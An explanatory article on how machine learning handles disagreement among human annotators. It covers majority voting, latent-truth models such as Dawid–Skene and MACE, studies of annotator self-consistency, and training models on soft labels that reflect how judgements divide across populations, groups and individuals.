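# Multiple ground truths in machine learning: predicting the judgements of populations, groups and individuals

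## Why supervised learning assumes one correct label

In supervised learning, a program learns to label new examples from examples that people have already labelled. Spam filters and tools that flag abusive comments are familiar uses. The standard approach assumes that every example has exactly one correct label, even if the people who labelled it disagreed. Researchers have increasingly questioned that assumption, and some now build models that predict how opinion divides across a population, or what members of a particular group or one particular person would say.

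### Examples, labels and loss

Training starts from a list of pairs. In the notation of the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), each pair (x, y) holds an example x, say a photograph, and its label y. The model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it. It takes an example and returns an estimate ŷ of the label, and a loss function measures how far ŷ lies from y. Training changes the adjustable numbers little by little so that the total loss over all the pairs goes down. Where the label is a category, a common loss is cross-entropy:

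L = −Σ y_c log ŷ_c (summed over the categories c)

Here y_c is 1 for the correct category and 0 for all the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the model gives to category c. The zeros remove every term except the correct category's, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that category. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%.

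A model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its training examples, so low loss on them is weak evidence that it will predict new examples well. Developers therefore hold back a test set of examples not used in training and report accuracy, the share of test examples on which the model's answer matches the label. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Researchers may use the training set however they like, and then rank their models by their results on the test set.

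MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, is a classic case of assuming one correct label. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reproduce its public leaderboard from February 1999 in *Datasets*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning. A simple linear model got 12% of the test digits wrong, and the best neural network got 0.7% wrong. People can read practically all of these digits, so nobody had much reason to ask whose reading should decide the label.

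### Where the single label enters

In most datasets, the y in the formula is the outcome of a procedure, although it looks like a fact about the example. Teams recruit annotators, who judge examples so that developers can train or test a model on their judgements. The ground truth is the set of labels then treated as correct in training and testing. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes the usual order of work: a team collects data, fixes the list of permitted labels, has annotators apply them, and aggregates the results. Aggregation is any rule that turns several annotators' labels into one.

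An example can have a single label simply because only one person annotated it. Aroyo and Welty (2015) reported in *Truth Is a Lie* that standard practice was to give the vast majority of examples, often more than 90 percent, to one annotator each, with a small overlap only to measure agreement. When several annotators do label the same example, their labels are usually combined by majority voting, which *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes as the most common aggregation technique. In a yes-or-no task, the majority label enters the loss as a 1 or a 0. Test labels are usually produced the same way, so test accuracy also measures agreement with the majority.

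Assuming one correct label makes sense for tasks with a checkable answer. Plank (2022) criticises this assumption in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* but accepts it for questions on which annotators strongly agree, such as whether "learn" is a verb or what the capital of Italy is.

Teams also had reason to distrust any one annotator. About 49,000 people from 167 countries labelled ImageNet, an influential image collection, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. No team can supervise that many strangers, and some of them will be careless. A majority vote can correct many of their mistakes. If each annotator independently picks the correct label 80% of the time, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of five about 94%. This calculation assumes that a correct label exists and that annotators make their mistakes independently.

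Cost pushed dataset builders towards collecting fewer labels per example. *CROWDLAB* (2022) uses a set of easy images with about 50 annotators each, but warns that labelling budgets are typically too small for anything close to that. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that when annotators are unreliable, a benchmark does best with a single noisy label per example rather than a vote among several. The money for three labels on each of 1,000 examples could instead buy one label on each of 3,000, and for ranking models the extra examples are more useful than cleaner labels. This reasoning assumes random error around a correct answer, so it doesn't help when annotators disagree because they see the matter differently.

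Even when each item has one correct label, this procedure can fail to find it. On three real datasets surveyed in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), majority voting left between 10% and 35% of the labels wrong, and methods that estimate each annotator's reliability did much better. Errors in a test set can also change which model scores higher. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021), a smaller image model outperformed a larger one once originally mislabelled examples became 5% more prevalent in the test. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker repeated the labelling of especially hard items from well-known benchmarks. In three of their experiments, the majority votes of five annotators had zero reliability, meaning that a second panel's votes matched the first panel's no better than chance.

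### Ten annotators and one comment

In this invented example, the annotators' differences follow a pattern. Ten annotators, seven from group A and three from group B, judge whether one online comment is offensive.

| | "Offensive" | "Not offensive" | Share "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (7 annotators) | 1 | 6 | 14% |
| Group B (3 annotators) | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| All ten | 4 | 6 | 40% |

The majority label is "not offensive", by six votes to four. Yet group B is unanimous against it.

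Majority voting discards the size of the split, so a comment that divides the panel six to four gets the same label as one on which all ten agree. It also discards who voted which way, so no one can tell from the finished dataset that the four dissenters include all of group B.

The result is also not very stable. If only three of these ten annotators were picked at random, the majority label would be "offensive" in 40 of the 120 possible draws. With five annotators, it would still be "offensive" about 26% of the time.

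The loss then pushes the model towards a certainty that the annotators did not share. The majority label sets the correct probability of "offensive" at 0. A model that estimates 40%, the share of annotators who chose that label, therefore has a loss of 0.51 on this comment, while a model that estimates 1% has a loss of 0.01. Accuracy cannot reveal the problem. A model that predicts "not offensive" for a hundred comments with this pattern of votes scores 100%, even though every member of group B labelled all of them offensive.

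Something close to this pattern appears in real data. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) describes an index that Akhtar and colleagues designed for hate speech. For each example, the index compares agreement within groups of annotators to agreement between the groups, which identifies cases where each group is nearly unanimous on a different label. In these cases, the smaller group is outvoted whenever the panel has too few of its members. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) notes that Mechanical Turk annotators in the United States are disproportionately white and young, and cites evidence that aggregated labels agree disproportionately with white annotators.

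"Bias" can mean either statistical deviation from the true value or prejudice. If the average label counts as the truth, an annotator whose labels are far from it is statistically biased, but not necessarily prejudiced. The three members of group B may know something about the comment that the other seven missed, in which case any prejudice is in the average.

Dissent can disappear even before the vote. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators on paid platforms often say that requesters frown on subjective answers and that they lose payments if they depart from instructions. A member of group B who expects a penalty for standing out has a reason to guess what the others will say. If all three had done so, the record would have shown nine votes to one, and a later analyst would have found no disagreement between the groups.

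### Why annotators disagree

The importance of disagreement among annotators depends on its cause. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on language data, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators.

Some disagreement between annotators is simply error, because a person whose attention wanders may give an answer they would not give on another day. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Not all of that is carelessness, since people also waver over borderline cases, but it limits how much we can infer from a single label.

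Slips are an unlikely explanation for group B, however. If everybody pressed "offensive" by mistake one time in seven, the rate in group A, three given people would all do so on the same comment about once in 343 comments. A dataset of 10,000 comments would still contain about 29 such accidents, so we need to see the same split on many comments to conclude that the groups judge differently.

Other disagreements come from ambiguous items. Aroyo and Welty asked annotators how antibiotics relate to typhus in a sentence about the Second World War, when antibiotics were scarce and DDT was used to control the insects that spread the disease. The votes were a mix of "treats" and "prevents". Nobody disagreed about a plain sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. The task was the same both times, so the disagreement came from the wording of the first sentence.

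Unclear instructions can make annotators disagree even on simple questions. Plank gives "Does this image contain a bird?" as an example of a question with a single answer, but Fleisig and colleagues mention annotators who disagreed about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". Longer guidelines can increase agreement in such cases but make the labels worse. Aroyo and Welty give the example of a 2002 project whose guidelines required annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky has come somewhere to escape the chaos of the capital counts as placing her in the capital.

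Finally, people can disagree even when the text and instructions are clear, because they judge by different values or experience. Munir and colleagues describe work by Patton and colleagues on tweets from vulnerable populations in Chicago, in which community members flagged more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. Munir and colleagues attribute this to the community members' protective attitude towards their own communities. More annotators or better guidelines would not remove a difference of this kind, though this leaves open whether both answers are correct.

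In practice the causes mix, and it is rarely possible to tell them apart using only the votes. Group B's members could all agree because they share values, or because only they recognise a slang word.

### Four things a model can predict

A team that stops assuming its model should predict the majority label has to decide what the model should predict instead. Xu and Jurgens distinguish four prediction targets, and the ten votes lead to a different answer for each.

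The traditional target is one consensus label per example. Here it is "not offensive", and the model's task ends there.

A model can also predict the population distribution, which is the share of the whole population that would give the example each label. Researchers cannot ask the whole population, so they estimate these shares from a soft label, the share of annotators who chose each label. For the comment, the soft label is 40% "offensive" and 60% "not offensive". This is a good estimate only if the panel resembles the population. If groups A and B were equally large in the population, and each voted as its annotators did, the share who find the comment offensive would be (1/7 + 1)/2, or about 57%, and the majority label would change to "offensive".

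A group judgement is the label, or the spread of labels, that a named subgroup of people would give. For group A it is 14% "offensive". For group B it is 100%, but that estimate is unreliable because it comes from only three people. The phrase "group level" is ambiguous because writers use it for both the whole population and a subgroup. Xu and Jurgens, for example, use "group pooling" for a model that applies one labelling function to all annotators, and "group" target for a separate prediction about each subgroup.

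The last target is the individual judgement, the label that one particular person would give. One member of group A found the comment offensive, so a model that predicts "not offensive" for everybody in the group is right about six people and wrong about this one. Predicting individual judgements is not unusual outside the labelling of text and images. The Netflix Prize, a competition that began in 2006, gave entrants roughly 100 million film ratings from nearly 500,000 subscribers and asked them to predict how each subscriber would rate other films. Each subscriber's own rating was the correct answer for that subscriber, even if others rated the same film differently.

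The choice depends on what the prediction is for. A forum that must either delete the comment or leave it up needs one decision, even if it consults a distribution first. A filter that each reader sets for their own screen can use a prediction about that reader. The line between tasks that suit a single ground truth and tasks that do not is often hard to draw in advance, and *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes it as "poorly defined".

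### How researchers came to question the single label

Linguists had noticed persistent disagreement among annotators for years, but Aroyo and Welty wrote the best-known critique of assuming one correct label. They listed seven "myths" of annotation, beginning with the beliefs that each example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. They proposed showing each sentence to many people and keeping the counts for every possible answer. In their medical data, the relative pattern of answers stabilised at about 15 annotators per sentence. They also held that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", which goes well beyond what experiments on medical sentences can support. Their practical point does not depend on that claim, and they and their colleagues repeated it in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018). A dataset usually fails to capture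 disagreement because too few people saw each example or because a majority vote removed it.

Basile and colleagues extended the argument to testing in 2021. By then several methods could learn from multiple labels per example, but researchers still largely scored them against a single label, so reproducing the split among annotators did not improve a model's score.

A year later Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels, as opposed to errors. She thought "disagreement" implied that the competing views could not all hold, when sometimes two answers are both fine. She argued that assuming a single label distorts data, modelling and evaluation, so fixing only one of them is not enough. She urged researchers to publish each annotator's labels instead of only the aggregate.

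Cabitza and colleagues turned these criticisms into a programme called perspectivism. Its strong version holds that differing judgements should stay in the data and be used in training and testing. In the weak version, a team gathers many judgements but still reduces them to one label at the end. The programme extends to fields that look objective, such as medicine. In a study of 13 radiologists who diagnosed 427 images, no radiologist agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases. An extended version of the same paper (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) had cited still weaker agreement in the grading of ovarian cancer slides, with a score of 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures show that a majority label can be a poor record of what the experts think. They are weaker evidence that more than one perspective is valid, because a patient usually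 either has the disease or does not, and some of those doctors were presumably mistaken.

Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven leading venues, and describe the "single truth" approach as still the prevailing one. Among researchers who do model disagreement, Xu and Jurgens find that the prediction target has moved from the consensus label to individual annotators, then to groups, and recently to whole distributions, which few methods yet predict. The consensus approach goes back to Dawid and Skene in 1979. It assumes that every example has one correct label, and uses disagreements between annotators to work out which of them are reliable.

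## Estimating a single hidden truth from annotators who disagree

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight. Giving reliable annotators more weight could produce better labels, but measuring reliability seems to require the correct labels, which are unknown. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the annotators' reliability and the correct labels together. The method was intended for medical records, which contain errors and where the patient's true answer is unavailable. It was the first of many latent-truth models, named after the hidden correct label they estimate.

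### How the Dawid–Skene model works

In the model, every item i has a hidden correct label. Each possible label c has a prevalence p_c, the share of items for which it is correct. Each annotator j has a table of error rates, in which the entry π_j(c, k) is the probability that j answers k when the correct label is c. Unlike a single accuracy figure, the table can show, for instance, that a cautious doctor never misses a disease but often reports one that isn't there.

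The model also assumes that annotators err independently of one another, given the correct label. The likelihood, which is the probability of all the labels the annotators gave, is then:

L = ∏_i Σ_c p_c ∏_j π_j(c, y_ij)

Here y_ij is the label annotator j gave to item i. The inner product is the probability of the answers from everyone who labelled the item, if c were the correct label. The sum adds these probabilities over every possible c, weighting each by the prevalence of c, and the outer product multiplies the results across items.

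Dawid and Skene look for the prevalences and error tables that make L as large as possible. The hidden labels depend on the error rates and the error rates depend on the hidden labels, so they use expectation–maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between the two:

1. Hold the error tables fixed and calculate, for each item, the probability T_i(c) that c is the correct label. This is p_c ∏_j π_j(c, y_ij), divided by the sum of the same expression over all the labels.
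2. Hold those probabilities fixed and recalculate the tables. The new π_j(c, k) is the sum of T_i(c) over the items that j labelled k, divided by the sum of T_i(c) over all the items that j labelled. The new p_c is the average of T_i(c) over all items.

Users commonly start EM from each item's vote shares. No round of EM lowers the likelihood L, and Dawid and Skene call it a "slow but sure way" to the estimates. It can still stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so users often run it from several starting points.

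Suppose three annotators answer a yes-or-no question, and yes and no are equally likely before any votes. The annotators' current estimated accuracies are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, whichever answer is correct. The first says yes and the other two say no.

| If the correct answer is | Prior | Annotator 1 says yes | Annotator 2 says no | Annotator 3 says no | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.072 |
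| No | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.018 |

The probability of "yes" is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 0.8, even though most of the annotators voted "no". An annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 shifts the odds by a factor of 9, while one with an accuracy of 0.6 shifts them by a factor of only 1.5, so it would take six of the weaker annotators to outweigh the stronger one. The result also depends on prevalence. If "yes" were correct for only one item in five, the same votes would make the two answers equally likely.

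In the second step, annotator 1 gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer on this item, and the other two get 0.2 each, even though they were the majority. Adding up these fractions over all the items a person labelled gives that person's new error rates.

However, the votes alone cannot establish which answers are correct. If we swap "yes" and "no" in all the hidden labels, and swap the rows of every error table to match, L stays the same. The data therefore fit equally well whether we assume everyone is right 80% of the time or wrong 80% of the time. Starting from vote shares usually leads to the solution that favours the majority. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, resolved the ambiguity with a few items per label whose correct answers they already had.

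### Simpler annotators and harder items

With four possible labels, each Dawid–Skene table contains 12 free numbers, which is a lot to estimate for someone who labelled 20 items. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, reduced that to four. MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, assumes that an annotator who tries always gets the correct label, and that an annotator who doesn't try picks a label without regard to the item. Hovy and colleagues call the second behaviour spamming. Annotator j tries with probability θ_j and otherwise draws from a personal set of habits ξ_j, so the probability of answering a when the correct label is t is:

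θ_j · [a = t] + (1 − θ_j) · ξ_j(a)

The bracket equals 1 if a and t match and 0 if they don't. One spammer might always press the first button, and another might choose at random. Hovy and colleagues also tried a version with a prior that favours values of θ_j near 0 or 1, because they assumed that nearly everyone either tries or doesn't care.

"Learning Whom to Trust with MACE" tested the model on three Mechanical Turk datasets with expert labels. The model's estimate of each annotator's trustworthiness, θ_j, correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with the share of items the annotator got right, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for the annotator's simple rate of agreement with the others. The gain in label accuracy was smaller. MACE recovered 93% of the expert labels on whether one sentence follows from another, while majority voting recovered 90%. The figures were 94% and 93% for the order of events, and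 both methods reached 99% for word meanings because nearly all the annotators were nearly always right.

When Hovy and colleagues kept only the 75% of items for which the version with the prior gave its most certain labels, accuracy rose to at least 98% on all three datasets. This suits a team that wants a clean dataset and can do without some items, but the discarded quarter probably contains many of the items that people can reasonably read in different ways.

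Error tables help distinguish careless annotators from merely inaccurate ones. Paun and colleagues studied Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players mark what the phrases in a text refer to. One self-confessed spammer almost always chose "discourse new", the label for something the text hasn't mentioned before. More than 60% of phrases in a typical collection of this kind are new, so this strategy can be fairly accurate. In the Dawid–Skene table, however, the player gives the same answer with nearly the same probability whatever the correct label is. Their votes therefore multiply the probability of every candidate label by about the same amount, which has little effect on the model's estimate of the correct one.

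Later models also account for some items being harder than others. One version that Paun and colleagues tested subtracts an item's difficulty from the annotator's ability before calculating the probability of each answer. Difficulty adds parameters for every item, and the Phrase Detectives data were too sparse to estimate them. Hovy and colleagues left difficulty out of MACE and matched the accuracy of an earlier model that included it. A model that included difficulty but treated all annotators alike did slightly worse than majority voting on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

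Difficulty in these models means only that annotators are more likely to miss the correct answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" could grammatically describe either the bird or the cage. A latent-truth model can record this sentence as difficult, but it still treats one reading as correct and the other as a mistake.

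### Sharing information between annotators

In most crowdsourced datasets, a few people label a great deal and many label very little. In Phrase Detectives, half of the players labelled 13 items or fewer, and one labelled 3,395. An error table estimated separately for someone with 13 answers will mostly reflect chance.

Pooling means sharing data between annotators when fitting a model. Full pooling gives every annotator the same table of error rates. No pooling, as in the original Dawid–Skene model and MACE, estimates each person separately. Partial pooling assumes that individual error rates come from a shared population distribution, and estimates that distribution along with each person's rates. An annotator with little data gets error rates close to the average, while one with thousands of answers gets rates that depend almost entirely on those answers. The estimates approach those of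 full pooling if the annotators are similar, and those of no pooling if the annotators vary widely.

Paun and colleagues compared six models on four datasets, partly by hiding some of each annotator's labels and predicting them from the rest. Partial pooling gave the best predictions on the word-meaning and sentence-inference data. Its advantage over the original Dawid–Skene model was largest on word meanings, the smallest dataset, where Dawid–Skene overfitted to chance patterns in the labels. The two models did about equally well on the event-order data. Full pooling did badly on every dataset except word meanings, where the annotators were all so good that treating them alike did little harm.

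Phrase Detectives was an exception. Compared with expert labels, Dawid–Skene without pooling was right on 94% of items and MACE on 93%, but partially pooled Dawid–Skene was right on only 89%, barely above majority voting at 88%. Paun and colleagues attribute this to the mix of players, a few very good and many weak. A single bell-shaped distribution fits this mix poorly and pulls the estimates for the best players towards a middle where few players are. Partial pooling is a sensible default when each annotator has given few labels, but the assumed population has to resemble the real one.

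### When consistent dissent counts as error

All of these models measure reliability by closeness to the estimated truth, which comes from the same annotators. Someone who regularly disagrees with the others for good reasons will therefore look unreliable.

Suppose the panel from the previous section, with seven annotators in group A and three in group B, labels 100 comments. Everyone calls 30 comments offensive and another 30 inoffensive. On the other 40, all of group A says "not offensive" and all of group B says "offensive". The Dawid–Skene model infers that group A's answers are correct, because that explains the votes with fewer errors. The resulting tables show no errors for group A's annotators, while group B's annotators each appear to have wrongly flagged 40 of the 70 inoffensive comments, or 57%.

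Now suppose three members of group B label a new comment offensive and one member of group A labels it not offensive. A majority vote would make the comment offensive. Using the estimates above, and assuming that group A's annotators make mistakes 5% of the time, the Dawid–Skene calculation instead gives a probability of about 89% that it is *not* offensive. If an annotator disagrees with the estimated truth more often than not, the model can even count that person's "yes" as evidence for "no". MACE can't reverse a vote in this way, but it can reduce its weight to zero.

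Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, tested this with simulated annotators, 80% of them in a majority group and 20% in a minority. They varied the share of items on which the groups held different true opinions. As that share rose, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and MACE remained accurate about the majority's opinions but became less accurate about the minority's. MACE's estimates of annotator competence had a correlation of 0.58 with the assigned values, compared with 0.81 for NUTMEG, which estimates one truth per subgroup. A team relying on MACE could therefore mistake good annotators who disagree for poor ones. Because the simulation assigns each group a true opinion, it shows how the failure happens but not how common it is.

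Giving dissenters less weight is sometimes right. If group B had misread the instructions, its members would have produced the same 100 sets of votes and the same error tables, and the model's answer would be an improvement. Researchers need more than a single round of votes to tell the two situations apart.

Chew and colleagues set out what is missing by splitting a recorded label into parts. With items indexed by i, annotators by j and occasions by t, their model is:

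Y_ijt = μ_i + β_i + ρ_j + σ_ijt

The correct label is μ_i, and the other terms are sources of error. β_i comes from the item, as with the talking bird. ρ_j is a stable tendency of the annotator, such as repeating a mistake because they lack medical knowledge. σ_ijt is whatever was different on that occasion, such as tiredness. In another version of the model, the true label can differ from person to person, so a stable tendency may be part of someone's view rather than an error. But if each annotator labels each item only once, the data cannot show whether they would repeat an unexpected answer on another day, and the direct way to find out is to have them label the item again.

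### Whether people repeat their own judgements

Researchers seldom ask annotators to label the same item again. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported how far annotators agreed with their own earlier labels. More than half of those were about machine translation.

They then ran the experiment themselves on four tasks: spotting offensive language, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether a word refers to something. They chose 50 items per task on which earlier annotators had disagreed a lot. Sixteen people labelled every item twice, two weeks apart.

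| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Sentence inference | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Reference | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Overall, two different people disagreed on 33% of items, and one person disagreed with their own earlier answer on 26%. On these items, changing the person therefore added only about 7 percentage points of disagreement. All sixteen annotators were inconsistent to some degree, repeating between 67.5% and 81.5% of their labels. The study is small, and its items were deliberately contentious, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary material. An earlier study of hate speech by some of the same researchers found almost the same self-agreement, 74.5%, over a similar interval.

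Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to learn why people disagree by comparing how consistently annotators repeat their own answers with how often they agree with each other. If annotators repeat their own answers but differ from each other, they probably hold different views. If they change their own answers and also differ from each other, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. Only 14.5% of the items fell into the "different views" category. The offensive language task had fewer such items than the sentence inference task, although offensiveness is supposedly a matter of opinion. The idea is reasonable, but it failed the study's only direct test, in which two researchers read the items and marked each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two agreed little with each other, and the categories they finally settled on did not explain the annotators' agreement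 figures.

Self-agreement depends partly on how long annotators wait before seeing an item again. After a few minutes they may simply remember their answer, and Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which self-agreement fell as the interval grew. The task also matters. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story. The expert did this three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the expert's segment boundaries scored between 0.47 and 0.73, but the labels only between 0.17 and 0.29. The expert had devised the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. In two of the myths, the expert often moved a role to a segment just before or after the one given it on an earlier reading, which looks more like a shifting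 interpretation than carelessness. Because the study had only one annotator, it can't show how typical this is.

Annotators can agree more with each other than with their own earlier scores. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for how subjective they were. Their second scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, which was higher than the correlation between either annotator's first and second scores. Some of this is expected, because the 250 texts included many on which the pair had originally been far apart, and extreme gaps tend to shrink on a second measurement even when nobody has changed their mind.

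Annotators may also change their answers because they have learned from practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people identify techniques of social influence in 30 dialogues, label about 174 more, and then label the original 30 again from scratch. Self-agreement averaged 0.442 on a scale that corrects for chance, compared with about 0.32 between different annotators. It was higher among psychologists and communication experts (0.514) than among parents, teachers and adolescents (0.394). In the second round, the annotators worked faster and usually gave more detailed explanations, and the experts listed 3.27 possible consequences per dialogue, up from 2.28. Some annotators had apparently got better at the task. If so, a model that treats both rounds as equally noisy readings of one fixed opinion will average a beginner's answer with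 a practised one.

### Letting annotators judge their own reasons

Asking an annotator the same question again can show that their answer changed, but not whether it was a mistake. To find out, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked the annotators themselves. Their task was natural language inference, in which an annotator reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

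In the first round, four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. They could choose more than one label per item, and produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs in total. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether every explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label on an item as an error if everyone who gave it rejected their own explanation. Unlike in a latent-truth model, a lone dissenter who stands by their explanation keeps their label.

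In one example, the premise says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second sentence says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit, and everyone accepted their explanations. One chose entailment but later rejected it, as did everyone else. The fourth chose contradiction because the text says "5 or 6 cents, not $5". This annotator also withdrew the label, but two of the other three accepted the explanation. Contradiction is therefore an error if the annotator's own verdict decides, but a valid reading if the other annotators vote on it.

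When annotators checked their own pairs, they approved 89% of them. Of the 878 distinct labels across the 500 items, 129 (about 15%) were errors under the definition, which left an average of 1.5 labels per item. Removing these errors raised agreement between annotators from 0.35 to 0.50. Agreement rose to 0.69 when pairs were kept only if most of the other annotators approved them, instead of by self-check. By the annotators' own account, error made up a good part of the disagreement, but a good part remained without it.

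The rise in agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because deleting unusual answers tends to raise agreement whether or not they were wrong. Peer approval in particular is an indirect form of majority vote. The self-check is also imperfect, because annotators saw everyone's explanations in the second round, and some may have dropped a defensible answer because a colleague's reasoning persuaded them or because they noticed they were alone. Someone who misunderstands the task in the same way twice will also approve their own mistake. Three of the four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the fourth was one of the paper's lead authors, so the panel will miss disagreements that come from different life experiences.

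*ToxiREX* (2026) describes a similar exercise on more contentious material, with a consistent result. Annotators analysed toxic comments and then classified their own disagreements. They attributed some to an error by one annotator, and others to different answers that were both true, for instance because they picked out different aspects of one comment. Before this check, the annotators had given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. Correcting errors and counting compatible answers as agreement brought the figure to at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, with each side recognising the other's reading as valid but not sharing it.

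### Stable people and unstable labels

People who change a quarter of their answers to hard questions within two weeks can still have individual tendencies that show over many items, so it may be worth modelling them individually. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for such tendencies in the VariErr data. They trained a program on 250 items to recognise which of the four annotators had written a given label and explanation, then tested it on the other 250. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

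The text of an explanation depends heavily on the sentence it explains, so Chen and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted the part that came from the item. The program then identified the annotator from a single answer 57.3% of the time. Accuracy reached 96.4% when they averaged the numbers over 50 answers by the same person, because averaging shrinks whatever varies from item to item and preserves the annotator's habits, which correspond to ρ_j in Chew and colleagues' notation.

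However, the program recognised annotators partly by their writing style. One annotator wrote longer explanations than the rest, and another used more words such as "may" and "could". People could keep habits like these and still change their minds about every label. The labels themselves are better evidence of stable judgement, since one annotator chose neutral more often than the others and another chose contradiction most often. But all of these labels come from a single round in which nobody answered the same question twice, so they show stability across items and not across time.

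Chew and colleagues also analysed VariErr and found evidence of both item and annotator effects alongside the noise. Their test checks whether a dataset behaves as if there were one shared truth or a separate truth for each person, and a team could run it before deciding whether to aggregate. Studies with four annotators can show that people differ in lasting ways, but not how much of the disagreement in a large and varied crowd comes from those differences.

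### What a single label records

Because annotators don't always repeat their answers, a recorded label is only a sample of a person's judgement. In the offensive-language task, annotators repeated 74.4% of their answers. Suppose each annotator has a usual answer to every comment and gives it with probability q. Two answers match if both are the usual one or neither is, so q² + (1 − q)² = 0.744, which makes q about 0.85. If people are steadier on some comments than on others, the average q must be lower, though not below 0.744. A single label on a contentious item therefore differs from the annotator's usual answer between 15% and 26% of the time. A model that always predicted each annotator's usual answer would get that share of the recorded labels wrong, which is why some researchers correct test scores for inconsistency.

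Asking annotators the same question again can help if they have a usual answer. If q is 0.85 and the sittings are independent, the majority of three sittings will match that answer about 94% of the time. But an annotator may be consistent on most comments and evenly torn on a few. More sittings won't reveal a settled opinion on those few, and the accurate record is that this person calls each of them offensive about half the time. If an annotator has learned something between sittings, as seems to have happened with the dialogues on social influence, the team has to decide whether it wants the earlier or the later judgement.

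Inconsistency also distorts counts across many people, even when nobody is biased. If 10% of a population would usually call a comment offensive, and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 15% of the time, the expected share of "offensive" labels is 22%. Adding annotators makes the estimate more precise, but it still converges on 22% rather than 10%.

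## Predicting how judgements are spread across a population

Latent-truth models use annotators' votes to infer a single hidden answer. A model can instead learn to predict the votes themselves. Its training target is then the soft label, and its output is an estimate of how judgements are distributed across the population.

### Training on shares of votes

Training on soft labels uses the same cross-entropy loss as before, with shares in place of ones and zeros:

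L = −Σ p_c log q_c (summed over the labels c)

Here p_c is the share of annotators who chose label c, and q_c is the probability that the model gives to it. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, split this loss into two parts:

L = −Σ p_c log p_c + Σ p_c log (p_c / q_c)

The first part is the entropy of the votes, which measures how divided the annotators are. It doesn't depend on the model's output, so training can't reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the votes and the model's output. Because log x is never greater than x − 1, the KL divergence is never below zero, and it equals zero only when q_c = p_c for every label. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the annotators' shares exactly.

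For the comment that four of ten annotators called offensive, majority voting sets the target at 0 and a soft label sets it at 0.4.

| Model's estimate of "offensive" | Loss with target 0 | Loss with target 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.75 |

When the target is 0, the loss keeps falling as the estimate approaches 0, but when the target is 0.4, the loss is lowest at an estimate of 0.4 and rises on either side. That minimum loss, 0.67, is the entropy of a 60/40 split.

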